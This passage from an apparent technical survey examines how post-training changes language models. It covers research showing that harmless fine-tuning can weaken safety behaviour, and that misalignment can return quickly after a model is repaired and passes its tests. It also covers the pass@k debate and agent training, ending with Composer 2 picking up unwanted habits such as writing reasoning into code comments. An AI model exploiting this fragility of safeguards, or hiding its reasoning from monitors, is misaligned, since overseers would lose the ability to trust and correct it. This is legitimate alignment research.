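Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, add evidence about how broad the effect is. Narrow fine-tuning shifted the model's hidden states in similar directions for the training prompts and for unrelated test questions, much like the shared push in Section 4. They could also partly predict, from the model's hidden states before fine-tuning, which questions would get misaligned answers, so the outcome depends on something already in the model.

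### Training as compression

Later training can weaken a model's safeguards, even when that training has no harmful purpose. This problem is common, and emergent misalignment is an extreme case of it. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models are elastic, meaning they tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pre-training.

Their theory treats training as compression. A model that predicts a text well can store it in few bits (Section 6), so training on several datasets amounts to finding one code that suits them all, and the largest dataset has the most influence on the code. Let D₁ be the pre-training data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data, and D₃ a still smaller set of new data. As D₃ grows, the fit to each of the other two changes at a rate inversely proportional to its size:

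(change in fit to D₂) / (change in fit to D₁) ≈ constant × |D₁| / |D₂|.

If there is a thousand times as much pre-training data as alignment data, the fit to the alignment data changes about a thousand times as fast as the fit to the pre-training data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the softer one stretches further.

In their proof, Ji and colleagues model each dataset as a branching tree of possible responses and assume that the probabilities at the ends of the branches follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are very common and most are rare. They also assume the same parameters for every dataset, though alignment data is usually much more uniform than web text. They call this the main limitation of the theory.

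The theorem has two further problems. It describes a model fitted to all three datasets at once, so it ignores their order. In practice, alignment data comes after pre-training, which is surely part of the reason so little of it has such a large effect. The direction of the change is also unclear. Ji and colleagues define their normalised measure of fit so that a higher value means a shorter code, and they prove that it rises for both D₁ and D₂. Taken literally, this result means that the new data improves both fits, but their text treats the rise as a loss. The theorem therefore supports the claim about the relative speed of the two changes better than the claim that alignment weakens, which depends on the experiments.

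### Does a model spring back?

In the first of two kinds of experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights and saved three checkpoints along the way. They then trained earlier checkpoints on answers written by later ones, and later checkpoints on answers written by earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). They take this as evidence that models resist alignment. But the two directions used different training text, and the earlier checkpoints' answers may have been easier to predict.

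The second experiment is stronger. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on a smaller number of negative ones. The models that had seen more positive reviews wrote more positively at first, but they turned negative faster and ended up less positive. After the initial drop, the decline slowed. The same pattern appeared with safe and unsafe answers. If extra training simply made a behaviour more secure, the models with the most positive training should have stayed positive longest.

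The initial drop was steeper in larger models across Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, and a 72-billion-weight model also showed the effect. The drop was also steeper after more pre-training, across TinyLlama checkpoints trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. Both trends fit the theory, but they could have another cause. Larger models and those with more pre-training need fewer adjustable numbers to learn a task (Section 4), so they may just learn the negative reviews faster.

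When Ji and colleagues reversed the order and trained on negative reviews first, the models rebounded from that training too, so whatever causes the rebound doesn't affect only good behaviour.

### Drifting into sensitive directions

Springer and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They argue that alignment depends on a few sharply curved directions, along which a small change in the weights changes the model's answers a great deal. Training on an unrelated task may at first move the weights at right angles to these directions, but their path can still turn towards them.

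A model with two weights shows how. Suppose that changes to x have no effect on safety, that y has a sensitivity of 100, and that the new task's loss is −x − xy, with both weights starting at zero. Gradient descent increases x at the rate 1 + y and y at the rate x. At the start, y doesn't move at all, so a check of the first step would find nothing wrong. But as x grows, it pushes y along with it. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about t²/2, so the damage to safety is

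½ × 100 × (t²/2)² = 12.5 t⁴.

Training for twice as long does sixteen times the damage, which could make a gradual process look like a sudden failure.

Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this fourth-power law for early training. The result requires that nearly all of the sensitivity lies in a few directions, that training on the new task starts out almost at right angles to them, and that the curvature of the task's loss bends the training path towards those directions. They call the resulting damage "structurally inevitable", but it is inevitable only where all three conditions hold. They did not measure the third because it takes too much computation.

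Their evidence for the first condition is also limited. They estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers, after compressing each weight matrix's gradients to 4,096 numbers. If each answer supplied one gradient, the estimate could have at most 100 sensitive directions out of 4,096, regardless of the model. The sharp decline in sensitivity within those 100 directions is more informative. They also cite earlier work in which damaging a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safe behaviour, while damaging a random 3% had little effect.

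They then fine-tuned two small models on several datasets and had another model grade the harmfulness of their answers to AdvBench requests from 1 to 5. Training all the weights on school maths raised the score of Qwen3 1.7B from 1.24 to 3.42, a severe loss of safety from harmless data. The same training raised the score of Llama 3.2 3B only from 1.11 to 1.38, and training with LoRA left it almost unchanged at 1.10. Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but the LoRA result contradicts this.

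To connect the damage with geometry, they calculated δᵀFδ for each update in compressed form. With full fine-tuning, the value was higher for most of the datasets that did the most harm. With LoRA, the relationship was much less clear. The value grows with the square of the update's length, so a high value can come from a long update as well as from a sensitive direction. The comparison uses finished runs, so it doesn't test whether damage grows with the fourth power of training time.

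### A pull in both directions

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, describe the same fragility in terms of output probabilities. Their alignment score S is the probability that the model gives an aligned answer, averaged over prompts. They show that each step of supervised fine-tuning changes S through two forces. The driving force depends on whether the training text looks more like the model's aligned answers or its misaligned ones. The rebound force depends only on the model's current state. In the simplest case, where learning one token doesn't affect the others and aligned and misaligned answers use different tokens, it is

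−S × (concentration of aligned answers) + (1 − S) × (concentration of misaligned answers).

Concentration here is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens within each group. It is 1 if every answer in the group starts with the same token and 0.1 if ten first tokens are equally likely.

Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 90% of the time, and its harmful answers have ten equally likely openings. If every refusal starts with "Sorry", the rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If the refusals also have ten equally likely openings, the force is −0.08, about a tenth as strong. If the model with varied refusals refuses only 10% of the time, the force is +0.08 and pushes it towards safety.

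This formula contains no term for the pre-training data. The pull comes from how lopsided and how narrow the model's current answers are, so it should also act on misaligned models. Huang and colleagues tested this on base models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, after some basic training in following instructions. Models they had trained to be safe quickly lost that behaviour under opposing training, and models they had made misaligned recovered just as readily after training on benign answers.

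They also tested the effect of narrowness by training models on four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single fixed refusal to answers in many styles. Models trained on more varied answers became safer and lost their safety more slowly, even when the comparison started from the same level of safety. This was also true when the later training used ordinary instruction data, which has little to do with safety.

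Training can still affect a model after the behaviour it produced has disappeared. Huang and colleagues trained models on a behaviour, reversed it until the score was back near its original level, and then trained on the behaviour again. The longer the first round had been, the faster the models relearned the behaviour. This helps with restoring lost safeguards, but the same happened with misaligned behaviour, so a repaired model may pass its tests and still easily become misaligned again.

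Huang and colleagues' experiments only check that behaviour changes as the formula predicts. They did not measure the two forces directly, which would be impractical in a large model. The theory also assumes that the way one example affects another stays fairly stable during training. Its main result covers supervised fine-tuning with limited data, so it may not apply to a developer's full post-training.

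### Is smallness to blame?

A small alignment update can be reversed by an equally small change, since if adding δ to the base model's weights produced the aligned model, subtracting δ restores the base model. But the same is true of a small update that teaches maths, and it doesn't mean that later training will undo the alignment. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, kept its safeguards through LoRA training on maths.

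How alignment is trained also seems to matter. Varied refusals lasted longer than uniform ones, and changing an instruction in the training prompts stopped insecure code from causing broad misalignment. Neither method was designed to make the weight update larger.

Still, the experiments don't fully separate the effect of varied data from the effect of a larger change in the weights. Huang and colleagues don't report how far each set of safe answers moved the weights, and varied answers may have moved them further than a single repeated refusal did. A better test would train the same base model on narrow and on varied safety data, choose checkpoints whose weights had moved equally far and whose safety scores were equal, and then give both the same further training. If the model trained on varied data still kept its safeguards for longer, the size of the update could not explain the difference.

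## When does post-training stop being a small change?

Most of the models in earlier sections received far less post-training than developers now give their best models. If post-training updates are small mainly because post-training is short and uses small steps (Section 3), the low-measure claim could fail when post-training is long. The experiments below mostly concern task adaptation (maths, puzzles and programming), but training a model for long tasks can also change how it behaves towards users.

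### How much computation comes after pre-training?

In 2022, post-training used very little computation compared with pre-training. OpenAI used 3,640 petaflop/s-days to pre-train GPT-3, where one petaflop/s-day is about 8.6 × 10^19 arithmetic operations. For the largest InstructGPT model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of the pre-training figure.

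The share was even lower for DeepSeek's open model V3. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million GPU hours for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training, or 0.2% of the total. But DeepSeek used post-training to transfer reasoning ability from its separate R1 models, and the 5,000 hours apparently leave out the compute used to train those models.

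Developers have since reported much heavier post-training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) credits the model's performance partly to more post-training computation. xAI ran reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, according to its *Grok 4* (2025). Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, puts the amount at ten times what xAI used for Grok 3.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has gone further. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) states that the company scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pre-trained model, and that post-training took more computation than pre-training. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor says 85% of the computation went to "additional training and RL". If the other 15% is the original training of Kimi K2.5, the open model it started from, Cursor used between five and six times as much computation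 as the base model's developer. But the 85% includes continued pre-training, so the share for reinforcement learning alone is unclear.

Neither xAI nor Cursor gives absolute amounts in these announcements, so outsiders can't check the comparisons. Not every model is post-trained so heavily. Ettinger and colleagues report that pre-training still took most of the GPU hours for Olmo 3.

The share also depends on whether compute is measured in GPU hours or arithmetic operations. Epoch AI assumes that GPUs run at 15–35% of their peak speed in pre-training and 5–20% in reinforcement learning, which involves generating a lot of text. At the midpoints of those ranges, a developer who splits GPU hours equally between the two performs a third of its arithmetic operations in reinforcement learning.

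It is uncertain whether reinforcement learning's share of the training budget should keep growing as the budget grows. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) concludes from experiments with small models that it should. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model in which the best share for reinforcement learning rises with the budget and then falls, while pre-training always gets the largest share.

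### Does more computation mean a larger update?

Using more computation in post-training doesn't have to change the model more. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes to generating attempts, which does not itself change the weights. If a developer samples 64 attempts at each problem instead of 8, generation takes eight times as much computation, but the number of training steps can stay the same.

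How far a weight moves in a given number of steps depends on how consistently the steps point in the same direction. At the learning rate of 0.000001 in Section 3, 8,000 steps in the same direction would move a weight by about 0.008, or 40% of a typical weight of 0.02. If each step went up or down at random, the weight would typically end up about 0.4% of the typical weight away from where it began. With twenty times as many steps, the distances would be 800% and 2%.

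*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor trained all 1.04 trillion weights of Kimi K2.5. After each step of reinforcement learning, Cursor sent the weight changes to the computers that generate attempts. Each step's changes compressed to a few gigabytes, while a full copy of the model takes up about two terabytes at 16 bits per weight. As in Section 3, rounding may hide many tiny changes. The total change is also hard to infer from single steps, because later steps can reverse earlier ones or build on them.

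Measuring the total update requires the weights from before and after post-training, and developers of closed models keep at least one set private. So the claim that the update is small has not been publicly tested on the models with the heaviest post-training.

### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

Even if the weights move a long way, the selection claim could still hold. Researchers test it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt,

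pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems. After training, it always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 18 | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 60% |

The trained model is twelve times as reliable on a single attempt, but the base model can solve more of the problems given enough attempts.

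Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models (Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion weights, and Llama 3.1 8B) with versions trained by reinforcement learning on maths. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every maths benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts.

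In a separate training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell steadily. The model became more reliable on some problems but less likely to solve others even with many attempts. Part of the fall came from less varied answers, but sampling more randomly from the trained model did not fully reverse it.

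With many attempts, a model may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. Results on programming tests, which are nearly impossible to pass by luck, showed the same pattern as those in maths.

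Yue and colleagues also conclude that all the reasoning the trained models use is already present in the base models. The evidence for this is weaker, because they tested it on only two problems. They had the base model score the trained model's solutions and found them highly predictable. Their measure, perplexity, is also an average over tokens, so it can stay low even when a solution contains some very unlikely tokens. If the base model gives ten tokens in a 1,000-token solution a probability of one in a thousand each, those tokens raise the perplexity by only about 7%, even though the base model's chance of generating all ten is one in 10^30.

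A later experiment supports the selection claim for short training runs. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But its success rate on a single attempt was already 23.5%, so the problems were not far beyond its ability. The paper adds that longer training can produce modest improvements in reasoning.

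### What pass@k can't settle

Since no answer has a probability of exactly zero (Section 1), a base model will solve any problem if k is large enough. Even a program that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 will write a given 500-token solution about once in 10^2,500 attempts. In effect, the choice of k determines how rare a behaviour can be and still count as already present. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this problem and reply that their base models succeed within 128 to 1,024 attempts, few enough for researchers to run.

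A failure at large k is just as hard to interpret. If a base model fails 1,024 times in a row, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 0.3%. A trained model that solves the same problem half the time is much more useful, but training may still have amplified something the base model did once in a thousand attempts.

The distinction is harder to draw for long tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and the base model gets each one right one time in ten. It completes the whole task once in ten billion attempts on average, so no practical pass@k test would detect the ability. If training raises the success rate of each step to 99%, the model completes the task about 90% of the time. Whether training added a new ability or made existing ones reliable then depends on whether we count whole tasks or individual steps.

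### Can longer training go further?

GRPO, the method in many of these experiments, compares a group of answers to the same problem with each other, so the model learns nothing from a problem when every answer fails. With eight answers per group and a success rate of one in 100,000, only about one group in 12,500 contains a success. This helps explain why reinforcement learning mostly improves what a model can already do occasionally.

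Training can avoid this by starting with easier problems. As the model becomes reliable on those, its success rate on harder ones may rise enough for the reward to have an effect. A long run might then reach problems that the base model almost never solved. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for longer would eventually beat the base model at large k. ProRL, a 2025 paper, claims that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what a model can reason about.

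The *Composer 2 Technical Report* also concludes that reinforcement learning did more than reweight a fixed pool of solutions. Cursor gave the model more of the harder tasks later in training, and both its average score and its best-of-K score (the best result from several attempts) rose throughout.

The absence of a trade-off differs from the drop in pass@256 that Yue and colleagues found, but it doesn't establish the conclusion. If training raises the success rate on a task from 0.1% to 10%, pass@8 rises from 0.8% to 57%, even though the model could already sometimes solve the task. A stronger test would check whether the starting model catches up when given hundreds or thousands of attempts.

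The dispute was still open in late 2026. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disagrees with Yue and colleagues, while *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) summarizes the gains in its subtitle as "Finishing, Reliability, Rarely Reach".

### Putting old skills together

Researchers can also look for new abilities by teaching a model separate skills and testing whether it can combine them. These experiments can control what the model practises, so they depend less on guesses about what it saw in pre-training.

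In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, the number puzzle from Section 5. A balanced solution such as (3 + 5) × (10 − 2) has two subtasks of equal size, while a nested one such as 20 − (3 × (2 + 4)) puts one calculation inside another. Reinforcement learning improved performance on puzzles with more numbers and on solution shapes missing from the training data. The models mastered balanced solutions first and remained weak on some deeply nested ones. Learning to reuse subtasks in new arrangements is more than repeating stored solutions, but it is consistent with the selection claim if the base model already knew how to combine subtasks.

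*Select and Improve* (2026) tests that possibility with chains of calculations in which each result feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five parts when supervised fine-tuning had included two-part chains, but brought no improvement when fine-tuning had included only the separate calculations. The paper notes a conflict with earlier work in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills they already had, so the outcome probably depends on details of the task and the training.

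*OMEGA* (2025) also finds limits. Models trained on separate maths skills often scored above 69% on each, but almost always failed on problems that combined two skills. When a problem required a different strategy from the one in training, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

Including combined problems in reinforcement learning seems to help. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems in pairs, so that the answer to one becomes part of the other, and tests models on chains of three.

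| Model size (weights) | Trained on single problems | Trained on paired problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The comparison shows that the choice of problems can matter a great deal, and that a failure to combine skills after one training run is not a general limit of reinforcement learning. Because it compares two kinds of reinforcement learning, it doesn't show what the models could do before that training. On the current evidence, reinforcement learning can extend a skill well beyond the training examples, but it doesn't reliably teach a skill the model lacks entirely.

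### Midtraining and the missing border

Midtraining, the late stage of next-token training on selected text (Section 1), makes it harder to say what counts as no post-training. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) cites work in which a similar stage substantially improved maths performance after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) separates the effects of the three stages in a controlled experiment. With the same amount of computation, midtraining followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard problems unlike those in training. The model could apply its reasoning to unusual contexts only if it had seen at least a little of them in pre-training.

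Cursor found a similar link in a 30-billion-weight model. It gave three versions of the model different amounts of continued pre-training on code, followed by the same short fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting code earned higher rewards. Some of the improvement that appears to come from reinforcement learning is therefore due to earlier training.

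This makes the low-measure claim depend partly on how we classify midtraining. Suppose a model never solves a certain kind of problem after its main pre-training, solves it 1% of the time after midtraining, and 60% of the time after reinforcement learning. With the same weights and training, alignment and other post-training only amplified an existing ability if midtraining counts as pre-training, but created that ability if midtraining counts as post-training.

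Yue and colleagues' comparison starts from the published base models, so it can't show which earlier stage supplied the solutions. The update would also normally be larger if it were measured from the weights before midtraining.

Future models may have no clear boundary between pre-training and post-training. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) mixes midtraining data into the reinforcement learning updates. When tested for generalisation on 12-person logic puzzles, this method had the best accuracy and the best coverage (the share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts) at almost every budget. A model trained this way has no obvious checkpoint to call the base model, so anyone defending the low-measure claim would have to compare kinds of text or training signal instead of training stages.

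### Where does the small change end?

The effect of more training depends on the method. Continued pre-training on large amounts of code or maths moved the weights of some specialist models a distance about equal to their original length (Section 3). More than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning left most of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's stored weights unchanged. So continued training on text can clearly go beyond a small change, but reinforcement learning had not obviously done so in the longest run researchers could measure this way.

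New content is harder to add than a new style (Section 4). Reinforcement learning often teaches a model nothing when the content is too unfamiliar, as in the experiments where models never practised combining skills. This may partly explain why successful reinforcement learning looks like a small change. The method works best on problems where a small change is enough, and failed runs seldom become published models.

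Training on another model's answers avoids that limit. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version fine-tuned on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The fine-tuned model scored well above the base model at every k they plotted, unlike the models trained by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 had supplied solutions that the base model rarely or never produced, so post-training can widen a model's abilities when the new material comes from outside the model.

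Staying close to the starting model does not necessarily protect its abilities. When Yue and colleagues added a weak KL penalty to reinforcement learning, the model did about as well on one attempt as it did without the penalty, but its pass@128 was much lower. A model can lose rare correct answers even when the average change in its outputs is limited.

Larger models seem to need less change, both in the number of adjustable values (Section 4) and, among Llama assistants, in the size of the update (Section 3). But most of the evidence for this trend comes from models with at most 32 billion weights, and the trend may not continue if developers give their largest models much more post-training.

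### Agents trained for long tasks

Training an agent to read files, run commands and take other actions over many steps is a harder test of the small-change picture than training a model to answer a single maths question. Composer 2 is a useful example because its developer, Cursor, describes the training in detail. Cursor first continued pre-training on a large amount of code, then ran reinforcement learning in simulated programming sessions. The table compares Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5, both tested in Cursor's own set-up.

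| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (real sessions from Cursor's engineers) | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench (tasks on the command line) | 47.3 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (fixing software bugs) | 65.1 | 73.7 |

The largest gain is on the test closest to the training. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Kimi K2.5's developer reports a score of 73.0 with its own set-up, almost the same as Composer 2's. With suitable tools and instructions, the base model could evidently already do much of what that test requires, as the selection claim predicts. The other gains come from continued pre-training and reinforcement learning together, so they don't show how much each contributed.

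Cursor also trained the model to summarise its work whenever it ran out of room for more text, then continue from the summary. The final reward applied to the summaries as well as the actions, so summaries that lost important details became less likely. A base model can already summarise text, but selecting the details needed for the rest of a long task is a more specific skill, and ordinary web text provides little training in it.

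So the answer depends on which part of the claim we mean. Such an agent still gets its English and most of its general knowledge from pre-training, though Cursor added knowledge of code afterwards. Its post-training no longer takes a small amount of computation, and the public evidence doesn't show how far it moved the weights. Whether the agent has new abilities depends partly on whether we count individual steps or finished tasks.

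Long training can also produce unwanted behaviour. During reinforcement learning, Composer 2 started to write long chains of reasoning in code comments, or to use the command line and ignore its other tools. Cursor monitored the model for such habits and sometimes added rewards to correct them. Lightly trained assistants from 2023 are a poor guide to how much alignment training an agent needs, because post-training itself may cause some of the behaviour that needs correcting.
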